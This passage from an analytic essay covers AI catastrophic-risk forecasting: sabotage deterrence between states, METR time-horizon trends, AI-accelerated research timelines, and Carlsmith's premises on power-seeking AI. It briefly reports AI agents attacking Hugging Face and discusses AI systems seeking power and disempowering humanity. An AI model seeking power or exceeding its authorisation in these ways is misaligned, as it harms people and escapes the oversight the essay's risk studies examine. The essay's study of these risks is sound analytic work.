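which means when s is above 1 − N/W. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma in which winning alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint 3. Sabotage would then need to work only a quarter of the time. If winning were worth ten times as much as restraint, it would need to work 90% of the time. Abecassis thinks the prize may look so large to governments that a mere delay will not deter them. A punishment as costly as the prize is valuable would lower the 90% to 45%, but it would mean attacking more than the AI project, which makes war more likely.

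The formula also clarifies an objection that Hendrycks and Khoja quote from Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, three analysts at the research organisation RAND. The analysts argue that a country that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. In that case N is close to zero, and only near-certain sabotage would deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country could avoid sabotage by giving up only the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, while continuing to develop AI in other ways. This answer is reasonable if the rival accepts that distinction and shows it will leave the safer work alone.

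An agreement can provide that assurance, and it can also raise N by sharing benefits and safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument relies heavily on raising N. After they lower the payoffs from racing, a country in their game gets 3 from either racing alone or mutual restraint, 1 from mutual racing and 0 from holding back alone. They say racing is no longer dominant, but it is still never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races. The game becomes a trust dilemma only when they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to do the same. They intend the numbers only as a ranking, and they do not estimate how likely cooperation is.

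### Making the threat believable

The economist Thomas Schelling addressed a similar problem with nuclear threats. A threat to start a war that would destroy both sides is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be irrational. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling proposed "the threat that leaves something to chance". Suppose a country rates the harm from war at 100 and the harm from domination by a rival at 60. Choosing certain war to avoid domination would be irrational, but the country might take a step that carried a 30% risk of war, because the expected harm would be 30. A rival could therefore believe a threat to take that step.

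Making threats credible in this way requires leaders to give up some control. If they could always stop a crisis in time, the rival would have little to fear.

Schelling later distinguished between deterrence, an attempt to keep someone from starting something, and compellence, an attempt to make them do something or stop what they are already doing. Compellence is usually harder because the other side has to back down in public. A demand that AI companies stop building more capable systems would be closer to compellence, since they are already doing so. A demand that they never begin a fully automated research programme would be closer to deterrence, provided nobody had begun one.

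In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubt that threats of sabotage would be believable. They point out that the victim can make threats too. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If China feared such a response, it might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

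They also compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence on seven points, including clear attribution and the ability to retaliate after a first strike, and find that it does not clearly match on any of them. Hendrycks and Khoja object that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution because it works by pre-emption, and a developer that expects sabotage may hold back without knowing who would carry it out. But they also say that early, limited sabotage can serve as a warning to a rival that it has crossed a line. For that to work, the rival has to know who is warning it, since it might otherwise blame criminals, the wrong country or a runaway AI system, and carry on.

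History suggests that states are more willing to attack a weaker country's weapons programme than a superpower's. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, after which Iraq expanded its secret nuclear work. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 but decided against it, even though China could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Both the United States and China can now retaliate with nuclear weapons if attacked.

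### Keeping the conflict limited

Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to agree on a ladder of responses, from small and covert to large and open, so that each step gives the rival a chance to stop. They argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They are partly right, since a frightened government might attack a rival's project even without a doctrine. But a doctrine can make an attack more likely by leading governments to prepare for it and making it seem legitimate.

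In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how threats can backfire. Leaders tend to assume that their own peaceful intentions are obvious, and to see a rival's actions as more hostile and better coordinated than they are. Threats may stop an aggressor, but they can also make a frightened state arm itself, and its arming then looks like proof of aggression. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Sarah Kreps discusses a similar danger, that ambiguity about AGI will lead to miscalculation.

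MAIM could lead states to mistake a rival's defensive measures for hostility. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a rival hardens its AI projects and rejects demands for transparency and negotiation, other states will have ample confirmation of its "belligerent intentions". But a company has good reasons to protect its models from thieves and terrorists, and a government threatened with sabotage has a further reason to protect them. The threat can therefore produce the behaviour that the states making it would treat as a reason to attack.

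Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) shows how organisations can go wrong even when leaders are careful. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the war alarm instead, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

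Sagan argues more broadly that complex organisations have accidents, and that adding safeguards can create new ways to fail. A sabotage regime would create more of them, for example by placing covert teams inside foreign networks and using automated systems to watch for signs of a recursion. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that somebody involved will always fail to "get the word". Faster military decisions would also leave less time to recognise a false alarm, such as the one in which the suspected intruder was a bear.

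### What decades without nuclear war can show

Supporters of deterrence can point out that no nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. But 77 quiet years are compatible with very different levels of risk:

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one | Chance of one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
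| 3% | 10% | 95% |

The record is only twice as likely with a yearly risk of 0.1% as with a yearly risk of 1%. Someone who initially considered those two figures equally likely should now give the lower one a 67% chance. The yearly risk would have to be above about 3.8% for such a record to have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

The calculation assumes that every year carries the same risk, but 1962 was far more dangerous than most years. Near misses such as the one in Duluth give extra information, but analysts disagree about whether they show how close the world came to war or how well the safeguards worked. AI could also change the risk, for example by helping a country find its rival's nuclear submarines, which could tempt it to strike first.

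MAIM has no comparable record. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) treats the threat of sabotage as one of four possible scenarios for advanced AI and leaves its stability to future research.

### Multiplying the conditions

Suppose deterrence works only if states detect a bid, the threat to disable it is credible, and both sides show enough restraint to avoid a war. If each condition has a 90% chance of holding and the three are independent, deterrence succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time. At 70% each, it succeeds 34% of the time.

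Independence means that learning whether one condition holds would not change the probability of the others, which is unlikely here. Large, visible data centres are easier both to watch and to disable, so detection and credibility rise and fall together. Credibility and restraint may move in opposite directions, as in Schelling's argument. If each condition has a 70% probability, the probability of success could range from 10%, if no two ever failed at the same time, to 70%, if they always held or failed together.

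Failed deterrence can also be worse than making no threat. In the earlier example, the risk of catastrophe is 30% if rivals race and 5% if they coordinate. If successful deterrence is as safe as coordination, its risk is also 5%. If detection or credibility fails, the race goes ahead and the risk is 30%. If both hold but restraint fails, there is a war with a 50% risk of catastrophe.

| Chance of each condition | Deterrence succeeds | Race goes ahead | War | Total risk |
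|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 19% | 8% | 13% |
| 70% | 34% | 51% | 15% | 24% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 75% | 12.5% | 29% |

In this example, threats lower the total risk only if restraint is more than 44% likely. Below that, better detection and more credible threats raise the risk because they lead to more wars. The example's assumptions also favor deterrence. A state may carry out a threat that was not believed, so threats that lack credibility can cause wars too. And if sabotage only delays the race, so that "success" still leaves a 20% risk, the total in the top row rises from 13% to 24%, and restraint has to be at least 67% likely for threats to help.

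Delaney makes a similar calculation with his own judgements. He gives a 70% chance that China expects to lose its power, a 60% chance that in that case its attacks delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States then backs down. The product is about 25%. He describes the three premises as largely independent, but he does not need that assumption, because he defines the second and third as conditional on the earlier ones. His figures also imply how the other 75% divides up:

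| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |

Much of the danger of war falls within the 17%, though that figure is not a forecast of war. Some also falls within the 28%, which includes attacks that fail. Even the 25% involves actual attacks, so it does not measure how often a threat alone would be enough. Delaney notes that the United States might choose not to race visibly if it expected that it would be attacked and then give in.

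### A threat inside an agreement

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario subtitled "Plan A", combines threats with a treaty. The group thinks people can delay superintelligence but cannot prevent it, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. In the scenario, American and Chinese action delays it from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, so it is not evidence that such a deal is likely.

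Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the scenario, says that under the plan the two governments ban runaway intelligence explosions and move AI chips to licensed sites that the other side can audit. In an interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario, claims that about 99% of AI computing capacity is in large data centres that countries could declare. If he is right, the hardest part of detection would be finding the remaining 1% and checking that the declared sites did only what their owners said.

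In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critical account, Friedman describes a proposal to back up inspections with threats by putting Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia and deliberately leaving them vulnerable. The plan's name for this is "mutually assured compute destruction". As in the old practice of exchanging hostages, which Schelling also discussed, each side can destroy something the other values if the other breaks its promise.

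Friedman objects that Canada and Mongolia have interests of their own, and that vulnerable data centres could invite seizure or a first strike. The owner of nuclear missiles in submarines can wait, because the missiles can survive an attack and retaliate, but the owner of vulnerable data centres may feel pressure to act before losing them. This danger is smaller if the victim could still destroy the attacker's data centres, because a surprise attack would then leave both sides without their data centres and gain little. A false alarm would still be dangerous, but the victim could let inspectors show that nothing had happened, which is impossible under sabotage threats alone.

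Some RAND researchers would reduce vulnerability instead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on the Cold War, but proposes deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise favors mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war.

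The nuclear analogy does not settle which approach is safer. Hardening a missile silo helps a country survive an attack, which gives it less reason to strike first. Hardening a data centre has the same effect, but it also protects a secret attempt to build superintelligence. A rival cannot tell which purpose the hardening serves by looking at it from outside. Inspectors might be able to tell, but a government will admit a rival's inspectors only under an agreement.

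## The assumption that present trends continue

Governments would need years to negotiate inspections like these, and the time they have depends on how fast AI improves. Forecasters usually estimate that speed by extending a trend. Four trends matter for catastrophic risk, and each affects estimates of that risk differently.

The capability of AI systems determines when a danger becomes possible. Investment in computing power drives capability, and it also determines how many copies of a dangerous system can run and how many developers can afford to build one. Safety research affects the hazard rate once a dangerous system exists. Society's response determines the probability of a slowdown, which is the chance of coordination in the two-branch formula.

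Forecasters have much better data on the first two than on the last two. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), documented work on safety and alignment at the company grew by 77% from January to September, a rate that would double it about every ten months. But this figure counts weeks of work, and nobody knows how much safer a week of work makes a system. Growth also picked up after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so part of the trend is a reaction to one accident. Society's response is even harder to extrapolate because it changes suddenly, through events such as a summit or a treaty.

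### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure of capability is the 50% time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced for METR. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person takes. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs models on the same tasks and fits a curve to each model's success rate. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

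1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon completes 80% of four-hour tasks, but it is 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes.

Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives different doubling times depending on where the fit starts. The last two columns apply these doubling times to a model that starts with a 16-hour horizon. A working month of 167 hours is 3.4 doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is seven.

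| Fit starts in | Doubling time | Time to reach a working month | Time to reach a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 10 months | 20 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 15 months | 30 months |
| 2019 | 196 days | 22 months | 45 months |

Changing the tests also changes the trend. On METR's previous set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131, which would put month-long tasks 18 months away instead of 15. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake and cut recent horizons by up to 20%, which is about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at the fastest rate.

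Uncertainty about individual models matters more. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, a wider gap than that between 16 hours and a working month. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could not tell how much further its ability went. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and METR called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its tasks at the time.

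Extending the slower trend risks underestimating progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, while the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20. She wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts already felt much too conservative by March, although she did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally.

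Multiplying task length by the same factor may also not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. By Lee's figures, the leading models went from four minutes (GPT-4, March 2023) to 40 minutes (o1, December 2024), which covers most of the range where difficulty hardly rises. Some of the growth in that period may therefore come from using task length to measure ability.

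On 20 November, METR published a new version of its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new version includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

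### From test tasks to real work

A computer can score all of the original tasks, and none involves dealing with other people or AI agents, which makes them easier than much real work. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers, and thinks the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many workers.

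A biased sample affects the level of the trend more than its slope. If the people METR timed were all twice as slow as a true expert, every time horizon would halve, which would delay the forecast by only one doubling time. The slope changes only if the error varies with the length of the task, which is a real possibility because METR more often had to estimate how long humans would take on its longest tasks.

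Companies have begun to publish figures on how well AI agents do real work. At OpenAI, the estimated success rate of agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict.

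Whether real work is keeping up with the trend may depend on the success rate one chooses. A rough curve through OpenAI's four percentages puts the 50% horizon at about 54 minutes in March and 2.4 hours in October, doubling about every five months. The same curve puts the 80% horizon at 13 minutes in March and only 17 minutes in October. These 80% figures lie well outside the data and only illustrate how agents could attempt much longer tasks without becoming much more dependable. The success rate that matters for risk depends on the danger. An attacker who can try a hundred times needs much less reliability than a company that wants AI to run a laboratory unsupervised.

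### A curve that reaches infinity

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, relied on a forecast that extended METR's trend. The forecasters gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, then n doublings take

10 × D × (1 − 0.9^n)

months. This never exceeds 10D, so with a first doubling of four months the horizon becomes infinite within 40 months.

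The blogger titotal criticised this curve at length in June 2025, objecting among other things that its form largely determines the answer, whatever AI can do today. The table shows how long it takes to reach a working year from two starting points.

| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes four months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 44 months | 27 months |
| One second | 91 months | 36 months |

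The accelerating curve puts an AI that can manage only one-second tasks just nine months behind one that can manage one-hour tasks. titotal also argued that the curve fits past measurements poorly and that the forecasters gave little reason for choosing it.

The best defence of an accelerating curve is that AI which outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which a constant doubling time never reaches. This is a reason to expect the curve to bend at some point, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or that 10% is the right figure.

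Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, accept that disagreement about this curve can lead to vastly different predictions, so in August they added a method that starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. Its simple form assumes that the speed-up minus one doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo assumes that programmers are now twice as fast, that the excess doubles every five months, and that a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI once the speed-up reaches 20. Reaching 20 would take 4.2 doublings, until May 2028. If programmers are only 1.2 times as fast today, the upper end of what a METR study found, the date moves to May 2029, though METR thinks that study underestimated the effect.

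### How far the forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates several times. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, the milestone just described, moved as follows:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|
| First version of the AI Futures Model, around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 |

Changes of judgement account for part of this. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) say that Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, partly because of METR's new tests. He also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. For a model that starts with an 80% horizon of one hour and improves at a constant rate, those two changes alone bring the automated coder's arrival forward from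 69 months away to 44.

The forecasters also disagree with one another. In August, Halstead's median was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive after October 2070, while Kokotajlo gave the same chance that it would arrive after April 2030.

At that point, events seemed to be moving 70 to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. The three methods in the August model gave similar dates, which Lifland and his co-authors found somewhat encouraging. But the methods had the same authors and shared much of their model, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. By November, all three forecasters had changed their minds.

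### When AI speeds up AI research

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing researchers. They concluded that by October the company was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, and it is confident that faster growth in computing power is not the cause.

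The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that growth on this index since October 2025 has been 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth before late 2025 may have been unusually slow.

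Outsiders cannot examine much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from METR's findings that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Taking 80% of a twofold total speed-up on a logarithmic scale gives about the same number (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). The same calculation gives 1.2 for a total speed-up of 1.3, and 2.4 for a total speed-up of 3. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November.

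They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development substantially. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their methods give different dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |
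| Recent growth in AI's research judgement continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels keep rising | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up reported by staff continues | Mid-2028 |

The first method's forecast depends partly on a guess about AI's contribution in May. If that contribution was already 1.2, the speed-up must have grown more slowly since then, so the method gives later dates.

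How much the pace will change matters even more. The table below shows how long it takes, starting from 1.7 times the historical pace, to make the progress that would take two or ten years at the historical pace.

| What happens to the pace | Two years of progress | Ten years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| It falls back to the historical rate | 24 months | 120 months |
| It stays at 1.7 times that rate | 14 months | 71 months |
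| It rises 10% with each year of progress | 13 months | 48 months |
| It doubles with each year of progress | 11 months | 14 months |

The later results in the last three rows differ enormously, but the measurements are uncertain enough that someone who looked only at the first two years of progress would have trouble telling the rows apart. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *Quickly, There's No Time*, where he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He advises people to plan both for its arrival that year and for a longer wait.

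### What could slow the feedback down

Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, but even if it were true, it would be compatible with a much smaller speed-up for the company. If AI makes a share a of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

1 / (1 − a + a/k)

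If AI makes part of the research 12 times faster (k = 12), that part must be 45% of the work (a = 45%) for the overall speed-up to be 1.7. Even infinitely fast AI would then raise the overall speed-up only to 1.8, because people and experiments would still take as long over the remaining 55%. If the share rose to 90%, a twelvefold gain would make the whole company 5.7 times faster. The overall speed-up therefore depends mainly on how much of the research AI cannot accelerate.

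According to OpenAI, its agents succeeded on their own 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them, and 25% when writing code to serve models. METR has also tested whether AI can find improvements more cheaply than people. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, a human contributor costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best AI agents were better value than people only up to a budget of about $3,300, and the other agents did worse. The starting point was already highly optimised, and newer models could do better.

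Limited supplies of chips and electricity may also slow research. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI expected that by 2030 developers could train a model with about 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4, with electricity among the tightest constraints. That forecast allowed for several years of rapid growth, but spending cannot grow much faster than the economy indefinitely. A budget of $500 billion a year that doubled annually would exceed world output in about eight years. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it changed its view several times during the assessment and isn't confident in that conclusion.

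The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, considered that AI progress through 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. METR's work since the report appeared in February makes dramatic acceleration more likely but does not rule out the other outcomes.

### An arrival date is not a risk

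None of these dates is a probability of catastrophe. Timing affects risk through the time it leaves for safety research and for institutions to prepare. As a simple example, let dangerous AI arrive after T years and let safety research catch up after S years, with a hazard of 10% a year in between. The risk is then

1 − e^(−0.1 × (S − T))

if safety arrives later than the danger, and zero otherwise. The values in the table are invented.

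| What changes | Dangerous AI arrives | Safety catches up | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | Year 3 | Year 6 | 26% |
| Capability advances twice as fast | Year 1.5 | Year 6 | 36% |
| Safety research advances 50% faster | Year 3 | Year 4 | 10% |
| Both advance twice as fast | Year 1.5 | Year 3 | 14% |
| Governments delay dangerous AI by two years | Year 5 | Year 6 | 10% |

Dangerous AI arrives in year 3 in two of the rows, but the risk is 26% in one and 10% in the other. If AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research, earlier arrival can come with a lower risk, because the dangerous gap is shorter. The delay in the last row lowers the risk only because safety work continues during it. If safety work were also delayed by two years, the risk would return to 26%.

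AI progress can be fast while the present risk is low. Anthropic has set an early warning threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

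The danger may lie more in the models that follow. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, argues that if AI does more of the work on each new model, developers have less time to check each one before it helps build the next. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, while METR's assessment alone took 11 weeks. Lifland and his co-authors go further, saying that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher share human goals. They also think China could probably steal the method for training it. The arrival date does not establish either of these separate premises.

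Turning a forecast of when AGI will arrive into a risk estimate also requires estimating the risk for each possible arrival date. None of the surveys described earlier asked the same people to estimate the risk both if AGI arrived in 2028 and if it arrived in 2040. The AI Impacts survey did ask researchers what speed of progress would make them most optimistic, and they disagreed about whether faster or slower would be better.

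A forecaster therefore has to supply the conditional figures herself. She might put the risk at 40% if powerful AI arrives before 2029, 20% if it arrives between then and 2035, and 10% if it comes later. If she thinks the probabilities of AI arriving in these periods are 40%, 40% and 20%, her total risk is 26%. After reading the November forecasts, she might raise the probability of the first period to 70% and lower the others to 20% and 10%. This would change her expected dates a lot but raise her total risk only to 33%. Someone who thought the danger was the same whenever AI arrived would not change her risk estimate.

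### Gradual and sudden progress

Forecasters who agree on the arrival date may still disagree about how quickly AI will pass through the dangerous levels before it. Gradual progress gives people time to notice accidents and react. Suppose visible accidents occur at a rate of 0.5 a year during this stage, and one accident is enough to halve a later risk of catastrophe from 30% to 15%. If the stage lasts three years, the chance of at least one accident is 78% and the later risk averages 18%. If it lasts three months, the chance of an accident is 12% and the later risk averages 28%.

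But the stage itself may be dangerous. If the hazard is 2% a year while it lasts, the total risk is 23% for gradual progress and 29% for sudden progress. At 5% a year, gradual progress is slightly worse, at 30% against 29%. If Tan is right that a limited disaster would not slow the race, gradual progress would lose its advantage unless companies used the warning to make their systems safer without slowing down.

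### A hazard that changes over decades

The hazard rate can also follow its own trend. For example, the yearly chance of catastrophe could start at 1% and change once every five years.

| Trend in the yearly risk | Last five years | Risk over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every five years | 0.125% | 9% |
| Stays constant | 1% | 18% |
| Doubles every five years | 8% | 54% |

The estimates also depend on whether the hazard rate changes in steps or smoothly. If it changes smoothly at the same speed, the 9% for a halving rate falls to 6.5%, and the 54% for a doubling rate rises to 66%.

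Like the decades without nuclear war, a period without a catastrophe would be weak evidence about which trend is right. Someone who initially considered all three trends equally likely, and then saw 20 years without a catastrophe, would still give the rising trend a 21% chance, compared with 37% for the constant trend and 42% for the falling one.

Many people who work on existential risk assume that the risk will eventually fall substantially. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", and Ord argues in *The Precipice* that humanity could reach lasting safety if it survives this period. The philosopher David Thorstad examines this assumption in *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022) and asks how much reducing the risk this century is worth.

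If the risk of extinction is r in every century, humanity can expect to survive (1 − r)/r more centuries, which is four if r is 20%. Removing all of this century's risk raises that to five, and the gain is one century for any value of r. If each century humanity survives is equally valuable, someone who thinks the danger is very high therefore has no more reason to reduce it than someone who thinks it is low, because with a high risk in every later century, humanity would probably go extinct soon afterwards anyway.

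If this century is instead a time of perils, with a 20% risk of extinction that falls to 0.1% in each later century, humanity can expect to survive 800 centuries, and removing this century's risk adds another 200. The chance of extinction within ten centuries is 21%, compared with 89% if the risk stays at 20% per century.

Thorstad objects that the later risk has to fall soon and by a very large factor, and that the usual reasons for expecting this are weak. For example, settling other planets would protect people from an asteroid but might not protect them from hostile AI. He also doubts that richer societies would spend enough on safety to reduce risk that much and that quickly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner relies on such spending to reduce risk.

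Advanced AI could cause this fall in risk if a safe system prevented anyone from building a dangerous one. Gan's low estimate of the risk after a two-year pause relies on this kind of assumption. But a safe system might not control every other danger, or its owners might lose power to someone less careful.

The time of perils hypothesis matters to decisions even if it is uncertain. With a later risk of 0.1% a century, removing this century's risk gains 200 centuries if the hypothesis is true and one if it is false, so a 10% chance that it is true gives an expected gain of about 21 centuries. With a later risk of 1% a century, the expected gain falls to about three centuries. Forecasters who say that the danger will pass should therefore also estimate how low the risk will fall.

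## Relaxing several assumptions at once

A forecaster who changes one assumption at a time can misjudge how much each one matters. Suppose she believes an agreement between rivals would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 5% if AI progress is slow, but only from 30% to 25% if progress is fast, because inspectors would have little time to work.

| Progress | No agreement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
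| Slow | 20% | 5% |
| Fast | 30% | 25% |

An agreement lowers the risk by 15 points if progress is slow (top row) but by only 5 if it is fast (bottom row), so the apparent value of coordination depends on the speed she assumes. Starting from slow progress without an agreement, she might also add 10 points for fast progress and subtract 15 for an agreement. That would leave a 15% risk if both happened, but her table gives 25%.

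Assumptions can also move together, since fast progress makes an agreement less likely by leaving less time to negotiate one.

### Six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's chain in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is a good test case because he gave a probability and reasons for every step. He asked whether humanity would permanently lose control to AI systems by 2070. The systems he considered outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make plans to achieve objectives and understand how power over people could help them. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

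| Premise | Probability | A main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | Progress may be too slow |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | More specialised systems may do the same work |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | Training may remove the problems, or tests reveal them |
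| 4. Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Developers may have learned from earlier warnings |
| 5. They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | People may still stop them |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems might create a good future anyway |

The product of Carlsmith's six probabilities is 5.1%. He would have added a percentage point or two for similar disasters that do not fit all the premises. In May 2022 he wrote that his total had risen above 10%, but he gave no new figures for the individual premises. Small changes would have been enough, since adding eight percentage points to each of the first five and raising the sixth to 100% gives 10.8%.

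### Where society's response enters

The first premise depends on trend continuity, since its 65% comes from Carlsmith's forecast of AI progress. Someone who finds the recent measurements of AI progress convincing might now put it close to 100%. Even at 100%, if nothing else changed, the total would rise by less than three points, to 7.9%.

The second premise depends little on racing. Carlsmith gives it 80% mainly because he expects planning and strategic awareness to be useful for many tasks. A company with no rivals would still want useful systems, so a treaty that ended the race might leave this figure almost unchanged.

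Competition matters more in the third premise, which requires unsafe systems to look attractive. Carlsmith compares them to genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than people and will design vaccines or win elections in exchange for food. Scientists might keep the chimpanzees locked up at first. But a pandemic would create strong pressure to use them, and anyone who refused would fall behind those who used them.

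The third premise also combines mistakes with deliberate gambles. A developer might release an unsafe system because it passed every test, or might know about the danger and accept it for profit or power. Carlsmith notes that people have often risked their own lives for glory or an ideology. Better tests would help prevent the mistakes, while liability or an agreement would do more to prevent the gambles. The 40% estimate covers both, so a reader cannot tell how much either remedy would lower it.

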